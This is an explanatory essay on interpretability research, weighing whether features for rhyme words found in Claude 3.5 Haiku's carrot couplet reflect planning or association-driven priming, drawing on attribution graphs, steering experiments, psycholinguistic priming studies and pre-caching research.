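# Priming or planning: the skeptical reading of rhyme and intermediate-fact features in language models

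## How the rhyme features were found

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A model can begin a sentence this way without representing its end in any form. Whether models nevertheless choose some later words early is an open question in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line shows roughly where the second must end and what it must sound like there, while the words in between remain open.

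In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company had released the previous October. They reported that activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it wrote the line ending in "rabbit", and they called this planning. A skeptic can accept every measurement and still not call it planning. On the skeptical reading, the first line of the poem activates "rabbit" by association, an effect psychologists call priming, and the model pursues no goal. How strong a conclusion the evidence supports depends on what the team measured and the instruments it used.

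### Inside a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or special characters such as the line break. At each token's position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

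The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at one word can draw on the vectors at earlier words. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately.

Attention in these models runs only backwards. At the line break between the two lines of a couplet, the model's immediate task is to predict the first word of line two. Anything else it computes there can draw only on the text so far, and the result stays at that position, where attention can fetch it while the model writes the second line. A representation of "rabbit" on the line break would therefore form before any of line two was written and be available for every word that follows.

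### Features, graphs and interventions

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers try to separate these concepts by using an auxiliary network to find features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as a particular word or the state of Texas. People then label each feature by reading passages on which it is active. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own short labels as very rough.

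The auxiliary network in this case is a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the device in 2024 as a way of approximating an MLP layer with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Anthropic's variant, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in a methods paper published alongside the rhyme study, is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The transcoder then computes

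$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The first equation gives the activation of every feature at layer $\ell$; JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The second sums the active features' contributions to estimate the real MLP output as $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The rhyme study used a transcoder with 30 million features.

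Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers produces what the team calls a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model and found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time on a set of prompts with the easy ones removed. When they study a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms to correct for the differences between the two models, and they copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt, though it may compute it differently.

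From the repaired version the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others, and the output, on that prompt. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times the weight that connects the two. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that a feature for words rhyming with "it" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "rabbit" feature. Then it contributes 1 to the "rabbit" feature, and the total input to "rabbit" is the sum of all such contributions. A full graph can have millions of edges. Software prunes it to the most influential parts, and the researchers group related features by hand. Because they hold attention fixed, the graph includes the information that moved from one position to another and omits the reasons why attention moved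 it.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers test it by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity at a chosen place, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. They suppress a feature by holding it at a negative multiple of its usual value, and inject one by activating a feature that was inactive on the prompt. Steering does not need a transcoder. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average difference in activity between first lines that end in one rhyme and first lines that end in another, and add it to the residual stream at a single token.

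Activation patching, which becomes important in later work, doesn't require the experimenter to choose a direction. The experimenter replaces the model's activity at one place with the activity that the same model produced on another prompt. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, values the method because when steering with a feature has no effect, the experimenter may have picked the wrong feature, and a failure of patching can't be explained that way.

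### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team considered two ways a model could write a rhyming line. It could improvise, writing word by word and choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end, or it could plan, starting the line with a candidate ending and composing toward it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths meeting at the end of the line, one supplying a word that made sense and the other a word that rhymed. They found something else,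 which makes them more credible as observers but has less bearing on whether "planning" is the right description of what they found.

The researchers built an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". Features active on the token "it", at the end of line one, fed features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These fed features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", which were active on the line break (the newline token). From there, positive edges ran to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, which promoted the word "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for parts of the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

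Papers in this area often call the features on the newline planned-word features. A more neutral name is rhyme-target features, since whether they amount to a plan is disputed. They seem close to ordinary representations of words, rather than a special kind of feature reserved for plans. For their steering experiments, Lindsey and colleagues used a "green" feature that had played the same part in a different poem, and they mention that it is active over the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. If such a feature represents the word the line is meant to end on, that role must come from how the rest of the model uses it.

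Lindsey and colleagues first tested the features by intervening at the newline and measuring the effect on the line's last word. They suppressed features for the candidate words and for the rhyme sound, and injected others in their place. This strongly shifted the probabilities of the final word. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model ended its line on "habit", which still rhymes with "grab it". When they injected "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this broke the poem's rhyme scheme.

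The researchers then ran a position sweep, applying one combined intervention at one token after another to suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and boost "green". The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. This is partly expected, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at other tokens. The result for "green" is more informative, because boosting it could in principle have worked at any token, but on this prompt it worked only at the newline. It is unclear how strongly the researchers steered the model. Jacopin, who tried to repeat the sweep, complains that the study gives no steering strength or baseline probability and that its figures are interactive graphics without numbers. He did not reproduce the newline effect in open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports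 that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a 14-billion-parameter model.

If an early feature affected only the last word, the model could just be storing a rhyme and retrieving it near the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested whether "rabbit" also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They computed a second graph for one of those words, "like". The same "rabbit" features on the newline appeared in it, and they promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", with wording that suited the other candidate rhyme.

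The case for using the word "planning" depends most on this result. In forward planning, an early internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that make the later word fit. The experiments on the final word are relevant to forward planning, and the graph for "like" is relevant to backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as reasoning backwards from its target. Their evidence is that a "rabbit" feature raises comparison features, and that suppressing the "rabbit" feature changes the words in the middle of the line.

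To see whether the effect extended to whole sentences, the team repeated the interventions and let the model write the entire last line, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. The structure of the lines changed in ways that led up to the new ending.

To test beyond this one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. The researchers print a few of these successes, and in some the line leads naturally to its last word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the "rabbit" injection produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." and the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines fit the word in awkwardly, such as the end of a couplet about a bot named Claude, which says the bot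 "loved to chat like a rabbit". One line printed among the "rabbit" successes ends with "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit".

The "hare" line is a single example and so weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the injection activates a concept along with related ones at least as well as the idea that it sets a target word. A word that was merely activated might appear mid-line as easily as at the end, so it would help to know how often the injected word appeared there. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this.

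### What the authors conceded

Lindsey and colleagues reported finding rhyme-target features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have no feature for the word in question, or that the model may not always plan. The mechanism could be nearly universal in Claude 3.5 Haiku if the transcoder is missing features. But if the model often rhymes without the mechanism, it has some other way to find rhymes, and it is unclear how much that other way contributes in poems where a rhyme-target feature is present.

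The researchers also chose their published examples from the prompts where attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. They call these examples existence proofs and concede that they are "undoubtedly a biased sample". The selection is partly due to labour, since Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Maar and colleagues object that the evidence comes from a small number of persuasive examples on one closed model and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

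The replacement model is another reason for doubt. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases they capture a small fraction of what the model does, and the graph may show a mechanism that the original model does not use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes one way this can happen. In a toy model whose circuit was known in advance, cross-layer transcoders rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. The penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged this rewriting. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

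Steering answers part of this worry because it acts on the real model, but some of its results are stronger evidence than others. Within the range of layers that the researchers perturb, their method guarantees that the direct effects on other features agree with the graph, so agreement there proves little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. The rhyme study holds up reasonably well by that standard. Its main results are changes in the words the model wrote, which need explaining even if the arrows in the graph are wrong. Steering replaced "rabbit" with "habit", led the model to rebuild a line around "green", and redirected 70% of endings.

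These results show that an early feature can change the output, but they leave open whether the model has a goal or the context has only made a word and its associates more likely. If the "rabbit" feature is active on the newline and raises the probability of both "like" in the middle of the line and "rabbit" at the end, the model may be writing "like" because it helps it get to "rabbit". But the feature may also be active because of the mention of carrots and the sound of "grab it", and may then promote whatever usually appears with "rabbit", including similes, whether or not it leads to a rhyme. The same doubt applies to a second result in the study, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" and activates features for the unstated middle term, Texas, on the way.

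## What priming is, in people and in a transformer

In experimental psychology, priming means that people respond faster to a word, the target, when they have just seen a related word, the prime. Psychologists measure the speedup in milliseconds, relative to responses that follow an unrelated prime. Priming can occur even when the person isn't looking for the relation and has no use for it, which is why it appeals to skeptics about planning.

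### Faster responses to related words

The best-known early demonstration of priming is Meyer and Schvaneveldt's *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971). They showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were associated, such as BREAD with BUTTER and NURSE with DOCTOR. Swapping partners gave the unassociated pairs, such as BREAD with DOCTOR and NURSE with BUTTER. Both sets therefore contained the same words, so any difference between them could not be due to one set having words that were easier to read.

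"Yes" responses took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated pairs. Eleven of the 12 students were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs, and they did not make more errors on those pairs, so they were not trading accuracy for speed. In a second experiment, other students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both nonwords. They responded 117 milliseconds faster to associated pairs than to unassociated ones.

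Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered two possible causes but could not tell from their data which was right. Retrieving one word from memory might send a passive "spread of excitation" to words stored nearby. Or memory might work like magnetic tape, where moving between two places takes longer the farther apart they are. Meyer and Schvaneveldt also pointed out that the students might not have retrieved the words' meanings at all, since both accounts require only that the two words be close together in memory.

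Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed the first idea into a general theory of spreading activation in 1975, in which concepts are points in a network, joined by links of different strengths. Thinking of a concept activates it, and the activation spreads along the links, weakening with distance and fading over time. Activation from different sources adds up, so a word with a modest link to each of two cues can become more active than a word linked to only one. Koriat (1981) lists some results that psychologists have explained this way, including people's tendency to "recognise" a word that was never on a list because related words were.

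Activation can also pass through a word the reader never sees. "Lion" and "stripes" have little to do with each other, but both are related to "tiger". In 1986 David Balota and Robert Lorch tested whether "lion" would prime "stripes" through "tiger", an effect called mediated priming. They found the effect when people read the target word aloud, a task called naming, but not when people had to decide whether the target was a word.

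McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested an explanation for this discrepancy. In a word-or-nonword task, an obvious relation between prime and target shows that the target is a word, because a nonword isn't related to anything. People may therefore check for a relation and lean towards answering "nonword" when they don't notice one. The link from "lion" to "stripes" is easy to miss, so the check would slow them down and hide any priming. In one experiment, McNamara and Altarriba removed directly related pairs such as lion and tiger from the list. In another, they used a task that discouraged checking. Mediated priming appeared in both. Further experiments found that it was smaller than direct priming and that it appeared again with new words.

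It is harder to establish whether the middle term, "tiger", contributes to the priming. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued in 1992 that "lion" and "stripes" might have a weak direct relation, or occur near each other in text. *Mediated Priming does not Rely on Weak Semantic Relatedness or Local Co-occurrence* reports experiments that replicated the effect in a naming task and found that its size did not vary with relatedness or co-occurrence as McKoon and Ratcliff's account predicts. Psychologists have to infer the presence of "tiger" from reaction times, whereas researchers studying a language model can look for the middle term inside it and can remove it.

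### Setting association against expectation

A person who sees "bird" may respond quickly to "robin" because the words are associated, because they expect the name of a bird, or both. Psychologists distinguish automatic processes from attentional ones. In Koriat's summary, automatic processes run without intention or awareness and mostly use habitual associations. Attentional processes draw on a limited mental capacity, which is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. In most experiments, both kinds of process would produce the same result.

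In 1977 James Neely published a way to separate them. On each trial a prime appeared, followed by a target string of letters, and the subject decided whether the target was a word. Neely told his subjects that after BIRD the target would usually be a kind of bird, after BODY part of a building, and after BUILDING part of the body. On some trials the target broke this rule, so a subject who saw BODY and expected something like "door" got "heart" instead. On others the prime was a row of Xs, which gave Neely a neutral baseline for telling whether a prime had sped up a response or slowed it down.

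He also varied the time between the onset of the prime and the onset of the target, from 250 milliseconds to 2,000. The results depended on that delay:

| Prime and target | Associated? | Expected? | At 250 milliseconds | At 700 milliseconds and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, then "robin" | yes | yes | faster | faster |
| BODY, then "door" | no | yes | no clear effect | faster |
| BODY, then "heart" | yes | no | faster | slower |
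| BIRD, then "arm" | no | no | no clear effect | slower |

At the shortest delay, only association had an effect. BODY sped up responses to "heart", even though the subjects had good reason to expect something else, and had no effect on responses to "door". With more time, BODY sped up responses to "door" and slowed responses to "heart". Association helped with related words without slowing responses to unrelated ones, while expectation slowed responses to any word the subjects didn't expect.

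Neely later divided semantic priming further, into an automatic spread of activation, a strategic expectancy, and a backward check for a relation once the target has appeared, according to the University at Albany's page *James H. Neely*. People use the backward check when deciding whether something is a word but not when pronouncing it, which fits the difficulty with mediated priming.

The carrot couplet resembles the first row of the table. "Rabbit" is associated with "carrot" and also completes the rhyme, so both explanations predict that it will become active. Neely's result suggests looking for the equivalent of BODY and "door", a prompt in which the task requires a different word from the one associated with the context.

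### A rule for primed words

Spreading activation has a fairly direct counterpart in a transformer. Suppose the first line of a poem contains "carrot". At some later position, such as the line break, an attention layer copies information about "carrot" into the vector there. An MLP layer that learned in training to associate "carrot" with "rabbit" then adds the direction for "rabbit" to the residual stream. Attention can carry that direction to later positions. When the direction reaches the top layer, it raises the scores of "rabbit" and of words that tend to occur with "rabbit".

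The following rule describes the effect on the choice of the next word:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{context}) + a \cdot s(w, r).$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next word and $r$ is the active concept, which can be a sound as well as a meaning. The number $a$ is how strongly the concept is active when it reaches the position where the model is choosing. The function $s(w,r)$ is the strength of association between the word and the concept: positive for associates, near zero for unrelated words. The first term, $\log p(w \mid \text{context})$, is the logarithm of the probability that $w$ would have in this context if the concept were inactive. (Using the model's actual probability there would count the priming twice.)

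The sum has this form because a transformer computes the raw score of each word $w$ in its vocabulary as the dot product of that word's vector $u_w$ with the final vector in the residual stream. If the final vector contains an extra amount $a$ of the direction $d_r$, the score of $w$ goes up by $a\,(u_w \cdot d_r)$. In the simplest case, $s(w,r)$ is therefore $u_w \cdot d_r$. This rule is an approximation, because real models rescale the final vector before taking the dot product, and later layers may transform the concept before it reaches the final vector.

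To turn scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by the total:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{context})\,e^{a\,s(w,r)}}{\sum_v p(v \mid \text{context})\,e^{a\,s(v,r)}}.$$

Suppose that at some point in a line "the" has a probability of 0.30 and "hop" has 0.01, and that "rabbit" then becomes active with $a = 2$. If "hop" has an association strength of 1 with "rabbit" and "the" has 0, priming multiplies the odds of "hop" against "the" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1 to 30 to roughly 1 to 4, so "hop" is much more likely than before but still less likely than "the". A strongly primed word can therefore go unwritten for a long time, until the sentence reaches a place where the first term also favours it.

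The rule extends to mediated priming if one concept can activate another. Let "lion" be active at strength $a$, and let it activate "tiger" in proportion to their association. The contribution to "stripes" is then

$$a \cdot s(\text{tiger}, \text{lion}) \cdot s(\text{stripes}, \text{tiger}).$$

If both associations have a strength of 0.5, "stripes" receives a quarter of the original activation. That agrees with McNamara and Altarriba's finding that mediated priming is weaker than direct priming, though the rule would predict otherwise if the links amplified activation.

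The priming rule doesn't refer to the end of the line, so the association between "hop" and "rabbit" is equally strong whether or not writing "hop" makes it easier to finish on "rabbit". A planning rule would need a term for that effect.

### Where the analogy fails

Priming in people fades, but a transformer's attention can read the activity at a line break as easily ten words later as one word later. If a person keeps a word in mind for several seconds despite competing words, that might be a sign of effort. A "rabbit" feature at the line break stays available because of the architecture, so its persistence is no evidence that the model is maintaining a goal.

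Attention layers can read different amounts of the stored activity at each later position. They might read the "rabbit" direction strongly at one word and not at all at the next, so $a$ in the rule need not be constant throughout the line. A skeptic can accept this variation, but if $a$ were small everywhere except where "rabbit" helped to complete the rhyme, the association alone would no longer explain the behaviour, and we would want to know what was controlling the attention.

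Priming is also measured differently in people and transformers. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so it doesn't reach easy words sooner and there is no reaction time to record. Researchers compare probabilities instead. Neely's shortest delay, which was too short for expectation to develop, has no obvious equivalent in a transformer. The closest might be an early layer, but that is a guess about where slow processes would sit in a network.

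### Priming in a language model

In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested BERT on pairs of words that show priming in people. BERT is a transformer, released by Google in 2018, that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. The researchers compared the probability BERT gave a target word when the context contained a related word and when it contained an unrelated one. BERT gave the target a higher probability with the related word, so it showed priming in this sense.

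The effect shrank as the rest of the context became more informative. The rule predicts some of this. The change that priming makes to the log probability of a word is

$$a\,s(w,r) - \log \sum_v p(v \mid \text{context})\,e^{a\,s(v,r)},$$

and if the context already makes $w$ almost certain, the two terms nearly cancel. But Misra and colleagues also found that in informative contexts a related word could act as a distractor and make the target less likely than an unrelated word did. The rule allows for this only when the related word favours the target's competitors even more than it favours the target. If it doesn't, BERT is doing something other than adding up associations.

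This matters for the dispute about poems because the context is very informative at the last word of a couplet, which has to fit the line's subject and rhythm and also rhyme. The effect an associated word has in a vague sentence may be smaller there, or even reversed. BERT is also a weak guide to the size of any effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much later model that writes from left to right. The experiment shows that a transformer can behave as though words prime one another, but how much of a given rhyme comes from priming has to be measured in the model that wrote it.

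### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ask whether training leads a model to prepare for later tokens, and they set out two hypotheses. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at an early position because it will be useful later, even though it does not help with the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that information happens to be useful later too.

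Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token. Ordinary training makes pre-caching possible because the loss at a late position also affects what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Write $\theta_s$ for their use at position $s$, and $\ell_t$ for the loss on the prediction made at position $t$. The gradient that ordinary training follows is

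$$\sum_t \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta_s}.$$

The terms with $s < t$ adjust an earlier computation to improve a later prediction. In a couplet, one of them adjusts the computation at the line break to improve the prediction of the last word of line two. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, keeping only $\sum_t \partial \ell_t / \partial \theta_t$, and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier positions, but training adjusted each of those computations only to improve the prediction of the token right after it.

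The myopia gap is the difference in performance between a myopic model and an ordinary one. The gap should be close to zero if breadcrumbs are enough, and large if ordinary models rely heavily on pre-caching.

The researchers first built an artificial task that a model could complete only by pre-caching. They found clear evidence that an ordinarily trained transformer learned to do it, so the architecture and training method allow pre-caching. In natural language, their experiments on small models such as GPT-2 suggested much less pre-caching and supported the breadcrumbs explanation. But pre-caching became more important with scale, and it was no longer negligible in the larger models they tested.

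These results are averages over ordinary text, where rhyming couplets are rare. A model could prepare its rhymes and still show a small myopia gap, because couplets would contribute almost nothing to the average. The trend with scale also makes GPT-2 a poor basis for conclusions about a commercial model released five years later.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a trained auxiliary network to compress a model's activity on the opening of a text, excluding the final layer, into a short code. It then estimates the mutual information between this code and a token $\tau$ steps ahead, which measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the token. In text generated from a formal grammar, the information fell steadily as $\tau$ grew, and the code was mainly informative about the next few tokens. In a task that required finding a long path, the code carried a comparatively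 large amount of information about tokens further ahead. This held both for models trained to predict one token at a time and for models trained to predict several.

How far ahead a model prepares therefore seems to depend on the task, and rhyming is the kind of task that calls for preparing ahead. But mutual information cannot distinguish a plan from an association. If "carrot" activates "rabbit" and poems about carrots often go on to mention rabbits, the activity at the line break will carry information about a later word whether or not the model uses that information to produce the word.

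The same is true of pre-caching, because Wu and colleagues' hypotheses concern why a computation exists, while the dispute between priming and planning concerns what the computation does. "Rabbit" on the line break looks like a candidate for pre-caching, since the next token in the carrot couplet was "His", which the concept of a rabbit does little to predict. It could still be priming, because ordinary training could teach a model to store associates on line breaks if the words of the next line are often related to them. Later positions could then use the stored activity as the priming rule describes, raising the scores of related words without regard to how the line will end.

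## The argument that rhyme words are primed, premise by premise

No single author has set out the whole skeptical argument about the carrot couplet. Parts of it are in research papers whose authors reject its conclusion. Other parts come from readers, most of them pseudonymous, who discussed Anthropic's plain-language account on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

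1. The sound at the end of the first line, the line's topic and the couplet format are enough to activate "rabbit".
2. The "rabbit" feature is an ordinary feature for that word, and it is also active in text where the model has nothing to plan.
3. Steering proves that the feature affects what the model writes, but a primed concept would affect it too.
4. "Like a" and "starving" are associates of "rabbit", so association alone can change the middle of the line.

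A skeptic who accepts this argument concludes only that the evidence does not require a goal, because a simpler mechanism would produce the same results. The skeptic does not claim that the model has no goal.

### Activating "rabbit" from the first line

In a discussion of Anthropic's account, a commenter called aithrowawaycomm objected that the researchers had not ruled out that Claude activated "rabbit" simply because the first line contained "carrot". That alone does not explain why "habit", which has no particular connection with carrots, was also active on the line break. The attribution graph suggests a better version of the objection, in which the sound of "grab it" activates both candidates and the topic presumably favours "rabbit". In the same discussion, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, guessed that the candidates might come from an intersection of meaning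 and rhyme, with the model having learned a separate pathway for each, though he called this very speculative. Spreading activation predicts the same combined effect for a word linked to two cues.

Another commenter, og_kalu, replied that "carrot" probably was why the model arrived at "rabbit", but that this doesn't matter as long as the concept is present before the model writes the line. The reply seems right that the origin doesn't matter. A poet who decides to end a line on "rabbit" may well have got the idea from "carrot", so association doesn't rule out a plan. But a word that was only associated with "carrot", and served no plan, would also be present early. The first premise therefore removes early presence as a reason for thinking that the model is planning, but doesn't show that it isn't.

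The location of the feature is harder for the skeptic to explain. Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" and "habit" features active on the line break and nowhere else. If "carrot" activates "rabbit" as BREAD activates BUTTER, we might expect some activation of the "rabbit" feature on "carrot" or the words just after it. A weak activation there could have fallen below the transcoder's threshold. Otherwise the skeptic has to treat the line break as one of the cues, and say that the model has learned to activate words that fit the topic and the rhyme when a new line of a couplet begins.

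That is plausible, but the association is much more specialised than those psychologists usually study. It supplies candidate rhymes just before the model needs one. A skeptic who relies on it accepts that the model prepares rhymes in some sense, and disputes only what happens to the candidates afterwards.

### An ordinary feature for an ordinary word

The evidence that these are ordinary word features comes from researchers who argue for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports features in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, that "appear to simply represent the planned word", like the "green" feature in Claude. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The article depends on a noun that the model has not yet written, but features for "accountant" were already active on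 the word "is".

To find such features automatically, the team looked for features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either directly promoted the expected noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated them most. This procedure doesn't distinguish a planned noun from one that the prompt has merely activated. The team also tried a Spanish task, in which the model had to write the correct article before "pulpo", the word for octopus. The features they found were active on the English word, but the Spanish article depends on grammatical gender, which English nouns lack. This looks more like the model activating a concept than preparing a particular phrase, though the team had less success with the Spanish task overall.

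Olah pointed out that the features in the poem were general ones for the words, as opposed to "motor features" for saying them, and he counts this in favour of planning. A general representation of a rabbit could influence a comparison, a verb or an adjective as well as the last word, and a planner would need something like that. A plan can also consist of ordinary parts, just as a shopping list consists of words that also appear in recipes and is a shopping list because of how the shopper uses it.

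The skeptic can agree with all of this, but it is a problem for the planning reading. In the discussion of Anthropic's account, aithrowawaycomm complained, "Either that concept is 'last word' or it's not!" It seems that the concept is not "last word" and that other parts of the model have to supply the position.

Qwen-3 also shows that a model can activate the right word without preparing for it. One task in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is" because the number that follows is 1. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Some models that did poorly still had features for the upcoming number. Finding such a feature early therefore doesn't guarantee that it controls the words in between.

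### What steering can prove

Steering a model can provide evidence that reading its activity alone does not. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a model's activity, could probably predict many of the model's later outputs, even though the task requires no planning. Probes are also known to pick up information that a model never uses. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature and the line changed, which showed that the model was using the feature.

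These interventions did not rule out priming, because priming is also causal. Meyer and Schvaneveldt intervened when they swapped BREAD for NURSE next to BUTTER, and their students' responses changed. In the priming rule, suppressing "rabbit" reduces its strength $a$, and injecting "green" gives a new concept a large $a$, so we should expect either one to change the last word of the line.

The Qwen-3 team accepts part of this premise. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas is" already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later. The team would not call this planning unless the representation also caused the model to write "is", which it could predict without knowing the capital. So by their definition, an early representation can cause a later word without planning. They don't make the skeptic's further claim that the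 same could be true when the words in between also change.

Hacker News commenters disagreed most sharply about the "green" injection. The model found another rhyme when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but wrote a line that didn't rhyme when they injected "green". It seemed inconsistent to aithrowawaycomm that Anthropic counted both results as planning. Og_kalu replied that the "green" line wasn't supposed to rhyme, because the researchers had replaced the target word and the model had written toward the new one.

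The priming rule explains the two results by adding up the support for each word. When the researchers suppress "rabbit", the rhyme sound still supports "habit", which was the runner-up. When they inject "green" strongly enough, it outweighs the support the sound gives to other words. A planner with a replaceable target would behave the same way, so these results don't favour either explanation.

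But aithrowawaycomm also asked why the model didn't write something like "green habit", a question that is harder for the skeptic to answer than for Anthropic. If "green" is merely active, it should appear wherever an adjective fits, so the skeptic has to explain why the injected words came at the end of the line as often as they did.

The skeptic can also object that the interventions are too strong. In a different case study in the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues made the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms, which took six times the activation they had measured on a natural synonym prompt. They call that strength unnatural. The Qwen-3 team multiplied features by five in their article task. Interventions this strong show what a feature can do, but may exaggerate what it does in ordinary writing.

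Removing a feature is less open to this complaint. When the Qwen-3 team set the "accountant" features to zero, the models became worse at choosing "an", so the features had been contributing to the normal output. They had almost no effect where the correct article was "a", the more common article, which the models tend to write anyway.

### A writer that follows only associations

The fourth premise concerns the middle of the line. Olah gave a very small example of a model working backwards. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A" it has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel. A commenter called lsy, also responding to Anthropic's account, proposed instead that the question activates "astronomer", which correlates with "an" and so makes "an" more likely. Lsy did not discuss the couplet in this comment, but the same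 argument applies to it. People often compare things to animals, so "rabbit" may correlate with "like a".

A worked example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. In it, a writer chooses each word by the priming rule and does nothing else. After the first line of the couplet, "rabbit" is active with strength 2 and "habit" with strength 1. The word "like" has an association of 1 with "rabbit," "a" has an association of 0.5 with "habit," and each of the two nouns has an association of 2 with its own concept. All other associations in the table are zero.

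The table gives each candidate's probability when neither concept is active and the factor by which priming multiplies it. The writer chooses the candidate with the largest product.

| "Rabbit" | Words so far | Candidate | Ordinary probability | Priming factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | His hunger was | like | 0.10 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| active | His hunger was | a | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
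| active | His hunger was like a starving | rabbit | 0.02 | 54.6 | 1.09 |
| active | His hunger was like a starving | wolf | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| suppressed | His hunger was | like | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| suppressed | His hunger was | a | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| suppressed | His hunger was a powerful | habit | 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| suppressed | His hunger was a powerful | force | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

A writer that never considers how the line will end still produces the line Claude wrote when "rabbit" is active. When "rabbit" is suppressed, the writer switches from "like" to "a" in the middle of the line and from "rabbit" to "habit" at the end, which are the changes Lindsey and colleagues observed.

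The writer also prepares its ending by accident. It chose "like" because of the word's association with "rabbit", and "rabbit" is more natural after "like a starving" than after "a powerful". Words that usually accompany a target tend to make the target more likely, whatever the reason for writing them. Someone checking this line would therefore find that its middle led up to its last word.

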